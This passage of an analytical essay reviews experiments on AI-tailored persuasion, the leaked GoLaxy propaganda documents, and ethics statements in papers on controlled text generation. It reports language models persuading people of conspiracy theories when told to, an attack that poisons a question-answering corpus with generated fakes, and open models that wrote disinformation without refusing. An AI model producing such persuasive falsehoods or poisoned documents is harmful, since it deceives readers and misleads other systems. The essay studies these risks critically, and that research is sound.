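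Wrong facts halved the effect of a message on average, which matters because anyone who tailors from public traces is partly guessing. Suppose that correct facts add $g$ points to an untailored message and wrong facts take away $l$. If a share $p$ of the guesses is correct, tailoring pays only when

$$p\,g > (1-p)\,l, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{l}{g+l}.$$

Hackenburg and Margetts measured a loss of about 3 points when messages were tailored to wrong facts about the reader. If correct facts added 1 point, more than three quarters of the guesses would have to be right for tailoring to help on average. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), on charity appeals, reports a similar penalty. Wrongly personalised appeals did worse than generic ones in both of its studies, while correctly personalised appeals beat generic ones in only one.

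### Debates with an opponent who has the reader's details

Salvi and colleagues reported the best-known evidence in favour of tailoring. They had 900 people fill in a short survey on gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Each participant then had a written debate of about ten minutes with either a person or GPT-4, on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's survey answers. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

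The published headline is that GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2 per cent. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Raising even odds by 81.2 per cent gives 1.812 to 1, which corresponds to a probability of

$$\frac{1.812}{1+1.812} \approx 0.644 .$$

When GPT-4 with personal data and a human opponent without it were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 per cent of the time. This comparison combines the effect of tailoring with the difference between GPT-4 and a person. Without personal data, GPT-4 had 21.9 per cent higher odds of persuading people than the human opponents did, although that difference was not significant.

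To isolate the effect of tailoring, one has to compare GPT-4 with and without data. The original article reported a significant advantage for GPT-4 with data, but the calculation contained an error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reports that the odds were 48.7 per cent higher with data, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2.9 per cent lower to 127.6 per cent higher. A difference at least that large would occur about seven times in a hundred if the data had no effect. Salvi and colleagues now say they cannot conclude from this comparison that tailoring gave GPT-4 an additional advantage.

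Participants in the debates also had to defend a side that the researchers had assigned, and arguing for a position tends to make people hold it more firmly. In every group except the one facing GPT-4 with personal data, people on the whole moved towards their assigned side. Readers of an article or a social media post do not have to argue back, so the advantage might be different there.

### The density of information

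*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger experiment. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a set position. The conversations averaged nine minutes and raised agreement with that position by an average of 9.4 percentage points.

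The researchers tailored the conversations in three ways. They gave some models the participant's opinion and the reasons for it. They trained others on earlier conversations paired with this information and nine more personal and political facts. For the third, a separate model used the same data to choose the most promising of several possible replies. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than 1 point. The sample was large enough to make this small average gain statistically reliable.

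The number of checkable claims mattered much more than tailoring. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight ways of arguing, including storytelling and appeals to a person's moral values. Focusing on facts and evidence worked best, at 10.6 points against 8.3 for a model told only to be persuasive, while appealing to moral values did worse than that baseline. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, so tailoring was worth roughly as much as one or two more claims. This is a reason to doubt that the additional rhetoric in the AI-TRAITS texts makes them more convincing.

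The facts did not have to be accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o concentrated on information, the accuracy of its claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The errors seem to have been a side effect, though, because when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims without becoming more persuasive. Olejnik describes similar results from experiments by Lin and colleagues around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Conversations with a model shifted people's preferences between candidates, but less so when the researchers told the model to avoid factual claims.

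GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive. Part of that gain may come from a form of tailoring, because in a conversation the model answers each person's objections. But a conversation also takes longer and has room for more claims, and the experiment does not separate these causes. The 0.43-point figure measures only what personal data add to an exchange that already adapts to the reader.

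A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. Hackenburg and colleagues say that perhaps the most important limit on their findings is that few people may want to spend nine minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot outside a survey.

### Conversations that promote false claims

Opinions on policy are neither true nor false, although the arguments for them can be. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested false beliefs directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, a preprint first titled *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then talked to a model that argued either for or against it. A fact-checking program later rated 91 per cent of the theories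 as false.

A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary GPT-4o produced almost the same results. An instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the increase to 4.6 points but barely changed the decrease, which was 11. Even with this instruction, GPT-4o could mislead people by selecting facts that supported a wrong conclusion.

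The fourth experiment used newer models. When arguing for the theories, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. These models differed so much because of how their developers had trained them to respond to such a request, so more persuasive models need not increase false belief. But developers' training offers little protection when people use open models, which anyone can train further.

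Participants were much less willing to pass the claims on. They wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. When the model argued against a theory, the proportion who would share a post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude and Grok argued for a theory, that proportion rose by between 8 and 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant. After the first experiment, a second conversation refuted the model's false claims, and belief ended up 5.8 points below where it had started. But this correction came immediately and from the same researchers, whereas people who meet a falsehood online may never see one.

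These conversations were personal in that participants described the theory in their own words and the model replied to them. Costello and colleagues had no group read a fixed text or talk to a model that ignored their replies, so their results don't show how much of the effect came from adapting to the person.

They did look for traits that made people easier to persuade. People who trusted AI more shifted further in both directions, while frequent users of AI and more educated people shifted somewhat less. Age, race, religiosity and political identification made no reliable difference. Personas usually contain these last four traits, which suggests that a persona would be a poor guide to who is easy to persuade. It might still help a writer decide which argument to use.

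### Why the results differ

Two small studies from late 2026 add to the range of methods but do not settle the dispute. For *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. Every text by a model was tailored to the reader's profile. GPT-4's tailored texts changed opinions no more than neutral texts did. Training a small open model on persuasive arguments made its texts more effective, but the study included no untailored versions for comparison, so it cannot show what tailoring contributed.

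Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people wear a virtual reality headset and talk to GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions on everyday subjects such as social media and the cost of living. In half of the conversations, the model received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size. People moved towards its position in 53 per cent of those conversations and in 26 per cent of the others. In the conversations with data, the model was also told to guess the person's state and choose a suitable tone. It asked fewer questions, so a more assertive style could explain some of the difference. With only 24 people, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

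| Study | Format | Subject | What the model had to work with | Tailored compared with untailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One message | Four policy positions | 1 to 9 personal facts | 1.4 points worse, not significant |
| Salvi and colleagues | Written debate | 30 social and political questions | 6 personal facts | Odds 48.7% higher, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Conversation | 707 political issues | Opinion and reasons, in some versions with 9 more facts | 0.43 points better |
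| Wei and colleagues | Spoken conversation | Everyday opinions | Heart rate and pupil size | 0.57 points better on a 7-point scale |
| Costello and colleagues | Conversation | Conspiracy theories | The participant's own words | No untailored version |
| Dalmiere and colleagues | Written texts | Ten political questions | Personal profile | No untailored version |

Much of the conflict between the results disappears when they are measured against the same baseline. GPT-4 with personal data appeared to have a strong advantage over a human opponent, but its advantage over GPT-4 without the data was smaller and uncertain. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) describes a similar pattern in an earlier experiment by Argyle and colleagues, in which GPT-3's messages changed attitudes but personalisation added only modestly to the effect of a well-written generic message.

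The format also affects what tailoring adds. The one large test of single messages found no benefit, while the results of all three conversational studies with an untailored comparison leaned towards one. A model writing a single 200-word message can only guess which of a reader's traits are relevant, whereas in a conversation the reader's replies can reveal them.

The kind of data used may explain some of the remaining differences in results. It is hard to infer from a reader's age and party why they oppose a footbridge, so models given only those details fall back on stereotypes. A reader's own reasons are more useful, but even those added less than a point in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* attributes the better result of its second study to a closer match between the people who created the messages and those who received them.

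Studies also differ in what they measure. Dalmiere and colleagues cite a study of 1,788 participants by Matz and colleagues, in which personalised messages from ChatGPT had more influence than non-personalised ones. According to *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, this line of research found that people perceive personalised content as more persuasive. People can rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds, as readers did in an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts.

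### What remains untested

Of these experiments, only those by Costello and colleagues tried to make people believe false claims, and they did not test tailoring. The others tested tailoring on opinions. Leite and colleagues studied tailored falsehoods but did not measure their effect on readers. It is therefore still unknown whether a false news report convinces more people when each gets a version tailored to them, which is the central question about personalised misinformation.

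An experiment to test what tailoring adds would need untailored, correctly tailored and wrongly tailored versions of the same false report. Researchers would have to measure belief and sharing, preferably again a week later, and then tell every participant the truth. They could use an invented event, such as the closure of a footbridge, so that no participant already knew whether the report was true.

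Tailoring may matter more for false news than for policy arguments, because a journalist reporting a real closure has to quote people who were there, whereas a model can invent a witness to suit each reader. But tailored details are easy to get wrong, and readers know their own surroundings. Someone who lives beside the footbridge would notice a made-up street more quickly than they would realise that a vague report was false. Readers who compare notes may also find that they were each told a different story.

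If the effect of tailoring were as small as the 0.43 points for policy opinions, it would be tiny compared with the effect of reading the article at all. In the survey by Goldstein and colleagues, reading untailored propaganda raised agreement with it by about 20 points.

### The GoLaxy documents

Some organisations want to tailor propaganda whether or not researchers can show that tailoring works. Internal papers from GoLaxy, a technology company in Beijing, give an unusually detailed view of one. Brett Goldstein (not the Goldstein who led the propaganda survey) and Brett Benson, both of Vanderbilt University, found the 399 pages in 2025, and they are now public in an archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that a disgruntled employee appears to have leaked them.

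In the papers, GoLaxy describes a Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, that collects posts from Chinese and Western social media, profiles individuals and produces messages aimed at them. The company claims to have profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress and to track more than 2,000 other American public figures and 4,000 right-wing influencers. The papers do not show how detailed the American data are or what GoLaxy does with them. Former US officials told The New York Times they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy campaigns in the United States.

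The campaigns that the papers describe involve choosing an audience more than rewriting a message for each person in it. In Hong Kong, GoLaxy identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts and spread messages that played down opposition to the 2020 security law. In December 2023, before Taiwan's election, it recommended messages that would exploit differences in public opinion there. It also used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise for China's pandemic policy, apparently to little effect. Most of the dated papers are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so some of this work was done before chatbots like ChatGPT were available.

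Accounts of the papers differ in how far they trust GoLaxy's claims. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes fake online identities that GoLaxy designed for a single target and that, according to the documents, were already in use in Hong Kong and Taiwan. In an essay that The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reprinted, Goldstein and Benson write that GoLaxy already carries out such operations. But The New York Times found it unclear whether GoLaxy had ever used GoPro to write and distribute targeted propaganda automatically, how well its campaigns had worked, or whether the technology could do everything the company promised. Goldstein himself told The Record that such identities are "in theory" tailored to the individual.

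The cautious reading is safer because a company describing its own product has the same reason to exaggerate as the Dark Clark operators, who reported successes to their superiors. GoLaxy denies building a bot network or profiling people psychologically, and says it has done no work related to Hong Kong. These denials are also hard to take at face value, since the company removed references to its national security work from its website after The New York Times contacted it.

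GoLaxy is also unlikely to be the only such firm. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) places it in a large Chinese industry of firms that monitor and manage public opinion, mostly at home but increasingly on Western platforms. It warns against both exaggerating and underestimating their impact. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that Doublethink Lab, a research organisation in Taipei, has analysed the leaked papers for what they reveal about operations against Taiwan.

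Such firms may gain from tailoring even if it persuades nobody. During the 2019 Hong Kong protests, Chinese state-backed accounts were easy to spot because they repeated identical lines and reused stock photographs. A model that writes every post differently, using local place names and the reader's idiom, removes that clue. The persuasion experiments could not measure this advantage because the researchers delivered every message directly to participants.

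## How authors defend publishing generation methods

Firms like GoLaxy can read published research. Researchers who publish ways of controlling generated text know this, and many add an ethics statement, a short passage on the harm their work could do. The statements quoted below all mention fake news, propaganda, misinformation or disinformation as a possible use. Their writers then explain why they are publishing anyway, but only some offer evidence.

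### Benefits that outweigh the risks

The simplest defence is that the method does more good than harm. In its three-sentence ethics statement, *Plug and Play Language Models* admits that "nearly the same mechanism" that removes toxic language could produce more of it. It calls such possibilities "inherent to general-purpose technologies" and concludes that "on balance this work creates more value than risks".

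The PPLM researchers tested one of the method's benefits by using it to steer GPT-2 away from toxic language after openings that named an ethnic or religious group. The share of toxic texts fell from 10 to 6 per cent for one group and from 12 to 4 per cent for another, but rose from 8 to 10 per cent for a third. The result was much clearer for strings that other researchers had designed to provoke racist output, where the toxic share fell from 63.6 to 4.6 per cent. This is good evidence that PPLM can protect a model against such strings. However, the researchers did not measure how much toxicity a user could add by steering the other way, and the experiment did not involve disinformation.

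They also steered GPT-2 towards clickbait, raising the share of samples that human judges recognised as clickbait from 36.3 to 60.7 per cent. The ethics statement does not mention the clickbait experiment, although clickbait is probably more useful to a dubious website than to a teacher or a novelist.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap Between Training and Inference of Bayesian Controllable Language Models*, offer no evidence for the same claim. Their method combines GPT-2 with a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to have the attribute $a$ that the user wants:

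$$p(x_i \mid X_{1:i-1}, a) \;\propto\; p(a \mid X_{1:i})^{\lambda}\; p(x_i \mid X_{1:i-1}).$$

The last factor is GPT-2's own probability for the next token, and $\lambda$ sets how much the classifier counts. The method takes 0.077 seconds per token, about a thirteenth of the time PPLM needs. When the researchers steered texts towards topics such as business or sport, an automatic classifier scored the texts 99.6 per cent on average for fitting the topic. One of the examples they chose to print, a text on sport, gives the swimmer Michael Phelps a career in the National Hockey League.

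In one paper's 47-word ethics statement, the researchers accept that people could use their method for "harmful language or political propaganda", add that many other text generators have the same problem, and say they believe "the merits of our method outweigh its demerits". They do not say what the merits are. Their experiments show better control and greater speed, which would help people write propaganda as much as fiction.

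### Protection through more research

In *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation*, the K2T researchers argue that "further research on controllable generation is necessary" if people are to have the tools to prevent misuse. They do not describe such a tool or say how K2T would contribute to one. They also suggest that steering a story towards both "woman" and "doctor" might counteract the stereotype that doctors are men, but they leave this for future work.

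Finally, they hope people will save energy by using K2T in place of methods that need a lot of training. The paper offers some support for this. For comparison, the researchers trained GPT-2 further to write stories from keywords, which took about 26 hours on one graphics card. Someone using K2T to write false news would also avoid that training.

Feng, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *DuNST*, describe more specifically how a generator could protect people. DuNST trains a model to write text with a chosen attribute when few labelled examples are available. The model generates examples for each label, predicts labels for a large amount of unlabelled text, and then trains on both. Feng and colleagues warn that this better control is likely to yield "more plausible texts like fake news and movie reviews". They add that the same texts could serve "as pseudo data in data augmentation for fake news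 detection", meaning that developers could add them to detectors' training data.

The DuNST experiments controlled the sentiment of film reviews, the topic of news articles and the toxicity of texts, but did not test whether generated text helps train detectors. One result is indirectly relevant, because DuNST itself learns partly from text it has written. It worked best with equal amounts of generated and human-labelled text, and adding more generated text made its writing worse. A detector might have the same problem if developers trained it on too many artificial examples.

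Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2023) found some evidence, in *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, that generated text is useful for training detectors. They asked ten models for news articles promoting 20 false stories, such as the claim that planes spray chemicals on the population, and collected 1,200 texts. They then ran 13 detectors on these texts and on 73 articles that people had written about the same stories. The three most accurate detectors had all been trained on news articles by both people and models. The best detectors scored 0.97 on a scale (AUC) where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

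However, the 73 human articles were also fake news, so the detectors were distinguishing machine writing from human writing, not true stories from false ones. Such a detector could flag a chatbot's accurate report that a footbridge had opened and pass a person's invented report that it had collapsed.

### Small additions to what already exists

Other researchers play down the harm instead of pointing to benefits. In *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation*, Pan, Kan and colleagues (2021) tested how false documents in a collection affect programs that answer questions from it. They built BART-FG, a model that blanks out names or phrases in a Wikipedia passage and fills the gaps with something different. Then they mixed the altered passages into a million real ones. When the fakes targeted the test questions, one system's share of exactly correct answers fell from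 62.3 to 29.5 per cent.

Pan and colleagues give three reasons for publishing the passages, code and model. The first is that "the danger of BART-FG in generating disinformation is limited", because it edits facts in existing articles and is not specialised in hoaxes, rumours or propaganda. Their own results make this hard to accept. They conclude that the model's fakes are as deceptive as human-written ones, and that others could easily extend the approach to other forms of misinformation. The fakes also misled readers, who answered 86.6 per cent of questions exactly right when the real passage came with three unrelated ones, but 69.1 per cent when it came with three fakes.

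Their second reason is that releasing BART-FG adds little harm. It builds on BART, a public model, so they call it "easy to replicate even without the released code" and think it "unnecessary to conceal code or model weights". BART is public, but Pan and colleagues had also trained it on Wikipedia to fill gaps with names and phrases, and anyone without the released model would have to repeat that work. Releasing it therefore helped would-be forgers a little.

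The third reason is a precedent. In 2019, Zellers and colleagues released Grover, a model that could both write and detect fake news, arguing that people cannot defend against a threat without a realistic simulation of it. Grover's later record is mixed, and in the test by Vykopal and colleagues its detector scored 0.59, little better than guessing. A defence built around one generator can evidently become useless against later ones, so this precedent best supports research that keeps up with current models.

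The argument that publication adds little also applies to newer work. In June 2026 Becker and colleagues released MINT, a collection of 10,278 false passages that they had used to mislead models. For each of 1,142 test questions, it has a plain false statement and eight rewrites in styles such as rumour, satire and propaganda. Llama 3.3, an open model, wrote all the passages, so anyone who can run it can produce similar ones. Most are about quiz questions of no political interest.

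The researchers added value by having two other models judge whether each passage contradicted the right answer and supported the intended wrong one. Only 26.9 per cent of the passages on factual questions and 37.3 per cent of those on moral questions passed both tests. The released data include these judgments, which help other researchers discard weak passages. The judgments also identify the passages most likely to mislead a model, so releasing them adds a small risk.

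### Secrecy, and changes of style

Vykopal and colleagues reject secrecy as a form of protection. They cite a motto from security engineering, "security through obscurity is NOT security", and argue that experts and the public have "the right to be informed" about what the technology can do. They expect their work to be "only marginally helpful" to people who want to deceive, since such people can easily try the models themselves.

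They support this by estimating that generating all 1,200 of their texts with ChatGPT would have cost about 10 dollars, or less than a cent each. Their results also show how little would have stopped a deceiver in 2023. Falcon, an open model, refused 35 of 120 requests and attached a warning to 11 of the articles it did write. Vicuna, another open model, and the largest GPT-3 model refused none and attached no warnings. This is the most direct evidence any of these researchers offer for their defence, though it covers only the cost of producing the text, not of finding readers.

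The study by Vykopal and colleagues gives an example of how publication benefits the public. In a preliminary version of the experiment, in March 2023, ChatGPT refused or added a warning in 25 of 120 cases. In the final version it did so in 15. Vykopal and colleagues attribute the drop to changes the developer had made to the model in the meantime. Users could not have known that this protection had weakened unless someone outside the company had measured it and published the results.

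The motto fits some cases better than others. In computer security, publishing a flaw pressures the owner to fix it. OpenAI can retrain ChatGPT after a report like this one, but nobody can fix the copies of Vicuna that people have already downloaded.

Researchers can offer a narrower defence if their method changes only surface features of a text, such as its length or share of nouns, to attract more comments. They can say that the method does not change the topic or meaning, and so does not make fake news any worse. But even if the topic and meaning stay the same, a false story that attracts more comments will also reach more readers. The defence would need evidence about how false articles spread, which measurements of grammar or predicted comments do not provide.

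### What conferences asked for from 2020

Some researchers wrote ethics statements voluntarily, while others did so because a conference required them. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, was the first to require them for every paper (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, *AI Ethics Statements*, 2021). For the 2020 conference, its organisers required a section on "possible societal consequences – both positive and negative", and reviewers could flag a paper for a separate group of ethics experts.

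The form's wording may have encouraged authors to defend publication by pointing to positive applications. When a form asks for good and bad consequences together, it is natural to end by saying which are greater, and few researchers will conclude that their own work does more harm than good.

The organisers' guidance also allowed researchers to write that a discussion was "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application. The guidance included a 191-word sample statement.

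The organisers dropped the compulsory section a year later. They had surveyed authors, held discussions and looked at what other fields did, and they reported that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. They replaced the section with a checklist on responsible research, which also covers topics such as reproducibility. One of its questions is "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" The guidance implies that authors should do so, but lets them decide where in the paper and how. The question no longer mentions positive impacts, so it does not invite authors to weigh them against the negative ones, but a single sentence may be enough for a truthful "yes".

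EMNLP, a major conference on language processing, also began requiring statements. This matters for methods like K2T because much of the work on controlled text appears at such conferences.

### What 1,898 statements contained

The 2020 rule left a complete record of how researchers in one field described the effects of their work. Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and half had 138 words or fewer. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, at 4,337 words, was OpenAI's statement on GPT-3.

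| Main subject of the paper | Papers | Opted out | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimisation | 125 | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 words |
| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 words |

The 10 per cent figure depends partly on judgment. Ashurst and colleagues read every statement of 60 words or fewer and decided whether its writers had opted out. They found 74 statements ambiguous and counted 45 as opting out. The figure would have been 7 per cent if they had counted none of the 74 and 11 per cent if they had counted them all, so the conclusion that most researchers wrote something holds either way.

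Researchers in language processing wrote longer impact statements than most. The statements in their 35 papers averaged 223 words even without the one for GPT-3, compared with 166 for papers on computer vision. Length is only a rough guide to effort, and it does not measure consequences. The GPT-3 statement was 26 times the average length, and less than three years later the operators of DC Weekly were using the model.

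Ashurst and colleagues counted words to see whether researchers focused more on the good or the bad. On average, a statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and 1.3 synonyms of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". They conclude that researchers tended to discuss positive aspects more, and suggest this is partly because researchers have an incentive to play down harm. A researcher who admits to a serious danger might reasonably worry about how reviewers will react.

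Word counts are weak evidence for this. They show that someone wrote "beneficial" or "harmful", but not whether a claim was plausible or supported. The gap between 4.6 and 3.6 is also modest, and many statements did discuss harm. The ethics statements on controlled text also describe the possible harm quite frankly, but they usually lack support for the benefit.

Nanayakkara and colleagues had already closely read a sample of 300 NeurIPS statements. According to Ashurst and colleagues, Nanayakkara's team sorted researchers' descriptions of consequences by whether the consequences were good or bad, how specific the descriptions were and how certain the writers sounded. The team also recorded the areas researchers mentioned, including privacy, jobs, the environment and efficiency, and what the researchers recommended to reduce harm.

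Papers on text generation vary in how specifically they describe harms and benefits. Liu and colleagues name a specific harm, political propaganda, but describe the benefits only as "merits". Feng and colleagues name a specific benefit, better detection of fake news, but say only that their texts could provide it. Pan and colleagues explain specifically why they consider the harm small. Readers cannot test the claim that a method has merits, or hold the writers to it, as they could with a specific claim.

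Two thirds of the papers in the collection had at least one author at a North American institution, and over 28 per cent had one at Google, Stanford, Microsoft, MIT or Berkeley. Only ten had an author in South America, and only three had one in Africa. Researchers in California may write their statements without thinking of the harm that a text generator could do in Bolivia or Ecuador, where the Dark Clark operation later spread its fake recordings.

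### The case for short statements

Researchers have good reasons to write only a few sentences about the social effects of their work. Someone who invents a basic method cannot foresee everything that people will do with it. The NeurIPS organisers recognised this when they let researchers with very general work opt out, and the PPLM researchers made the same point when they compared their method to machine learning as a whole. A long list of guesses might be less honest than a short admission of ignorance. Most researchers also have no training in predicting social effects, and trying to do so takes time away from checking their results.

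Compulsory statements can also become routine. Three quarters of the theory papers in 2020 included some discussion of impact, although it was optional for them. Some researchers may have had something useful to say, while others probably wrote a paragraph because the template had a heading for it. Ashurst and colleagues list the lack of incentives to engage deeply as one problem with the rule. If reviewers accept a stock sentence, researchers will copy it, and careful statements will become harder to notice.

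Ashurst and colleagues did not conclude that the requirement had failed, because some researchers used it to investigate ethical problems thoroughly, and because researchers in its first year had light guidance and few examples to follow. They recommend better incentives, clearer expectations and more open discussion.

Misuse is also easier to foresee for methods that steer news text than for a theorem about optimisation. The K2T researchers named misinformation themselves, so they did not need to predict a distant use. The support for a claim of benefit can be brief. The PPLM researchers referred readers to their experiment on toxic language in a single clause.

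## Whether positive applications justify publication

A short ethics statement is enough if the benefit it names is real. For generated text, the evidence of benefit is fairly good for correcting false beliefs and training detectors, but thin for journalism and accessibility.

### Corrections, newsrooms, plain language and detectors

Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, tested tailored corrections on 1,265 people around the 2024 American presidential election. Participants read a political statement on a subject such as immigration or inflation, rated their belief in it on a five-point scale, and gave their reasons. They then saw three short responses to the statement and could change their rating. In the control group, all three responses came from other participants. In the other group, one came from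 a bot that ran on GPT-4o-mini. A program guessed each person's preferred news sources and style of argument, searched more than 70,000 articles from ten outlets of the left, right and centre, and had the model write a response tailored to that person.

People who saw the bot's response moved 0.35 points towards the truth on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. That gap is about half a standard deviation, a good result for short messages. About 70 per cent of the people with a bot followed it at least once, as they would a social media account. The other participants they followed also held more accurate beliefs than those the control group followed.

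The experiment did not test a bot that wrote the same correction for everyone, so the gain may come entirely from the accurate information, not the tailoring. The researchers also told the bot whether each statement was true, which is the hard part of a correction. Proma and colleagues warn that a malicious bot of similar design could spread misinformation instead. Their bot used a commercial model with instructions and a database of articles, so repeating the experiment doesn't require a guide-phrase method.

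Moorjani, Krishnan and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Audience-Centric Natural Language Generation via Style Infusion* that more persuasive real news might help the truth spread faster than falsehoods. They trained GPT-2 on pairs of arguments in which people had judged one more convincing. But they checked only whether the generated text shared features with convincing arguments, such as readability, and did not ask readers whether it convinced them. One sample, on plastic bottles, includes the claim that producing plastic takes up to 47 million gallons of oil a year, a figure that GPT-2 added to the opening phrase it was given. A method that made real news more persuasive would also work on false articles.

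Journalists could use generated drafts, summaries and headlines. The work on Russian headlines was meant for news agencies that compete on speed, but a fast draft saves time only if it is quick to check. If a draft saves 40 minutes of writing but contains 15 details that each take two minutes to check, the reporter saves ten minutes. Steering the model adds to the checking, as GPT-2's false story about President Morsi showed. A newsroom would do better with a model that summarises reporters' notes without adding anything.

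Plain-language versions of official notices could help people with learning disabilities and anyone reading in a second language. Models can write for a chosen reading level on request, so the benefit is plausible, but the PPLM and K2T researchers did not test their methods on such readers. The methods would also suit the job badly, because a plain version of a notice about the footbridge has to keep the original meaning, and a guide-phrase method continues an opening line and makes up the rest.

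The evidence is better for detectors, as the test by Vykopal and colleagues showed, although it concerned machine-written text rather than false text. A steering method pushes a model towards words that would otherwise have a low probability, so detectors that look for very predictable text might miss the result. Their developers would therefore need samples of steered text, but not the program itself, because its inventors could generate ten thousand articles and share them.

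### Comparing the options

Even a method with real benefits can be published in a better or a worse way. Write $B(r)$ for the marginal benefit of a release option $r$ and $H(r)$ for its marginal harm, both compared with publishing nothing. The option is then worth

$$V(r) = B(r) - H(r),$$

and researchers should choose the option with the highest $V$. The figures below are invented and the units are arbitrary.

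| Option | Benefit | Harm | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publish the paper without the tool | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| Publish the paper and the tool | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Researchers who say that the benefits of full release outweigh its risks are right, but publishing the paper alone is still better. Adding the tool brings 10 more units of benefit and 40 more of harm, which lowers the net benefit from 70 to 40. If the tool added only 5 units of harm, full release would be better, with a net benefit of 75. The decision depends on how much benefit and harm the tool adds once the paper is out, and a list of the method's good uses doesn't show that.

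Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe who gains from each part of a release. A new insight matters most to experts who had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled users more, since experts can rebuild it from the paper, and trained weights help people who cannot afford the training. The people who gain most are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. For a text-steering tool, both a small newsroom and a small-time forger may be in that zone.

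Researchers have alternatives to full release. Moorjani and colleagues published their code and data but withheld the trained model because people could misuse it. Withholding it protects readers less than it seems to, since the team trained it on two graphics cards and anyone with similar equipment could repeat the work. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) also evaluates other ways to pursue the aims of open release.

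### If others would publish anyway

Researchers often reply that someone else would soon publish the same thing, and this does happen. After OpenAI held back the largest versions of GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their version, partly to show that withholding it was futile.

If others would publish an equivalent with probability $q$, a team's own release makes a difference only in the remaining cases, and its value falls to

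$$(1-q)\,(B-H).$$

With $q = 0.8$, the value of full release in the invented example falls from 40 to 8, and the value of publishing only the paper falls from 70 to 14. The benefit shrinks along with the harm, so publishing only the paper is still better. The reply shows that the choice matters less, but that is not a reason to choose full release.

The ranking can change if benefit and harm shrink by different amounts. Suppose that deceivers would get the method anyway with probability 0.9, but good users only with probability 0.5. Full release is then worth $0.5 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 60 = 44$, and the paper alone $0.5 \times 90 - 0.1 \times 20 = 43$. The reply therefore has some merit if deceivers are much more likely than good users to get the method anyway. Some states may employ people who could work out the method, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable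 wrongdoers, since many others have less skill and computing power.

Researchers should leave rival publications out of the decision altogether and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise every team may publish because it expects the others to, and the expectation comes true.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the general argument in a 1975 essay, cited here in its Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He considers a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover thinks anyone who judges actions by their consequences will find this hard to refute. He rejects the obvious reply of asking what would happen if everyone acted that way. If we take account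 of what other people will really do, that question leads to the same answer as asking about one person's act, and if we ignore them, it can justify disastrous choices, such as a country disarming alone among armed rivals.

That is a difficulty for Shevlane and Dafoe's rule, which also sets aside what others will do. The rule makes good sense for a conference or a large laboratory, whose policy others may follow, but less sense for a small team that knows three others are about to publish the same method.

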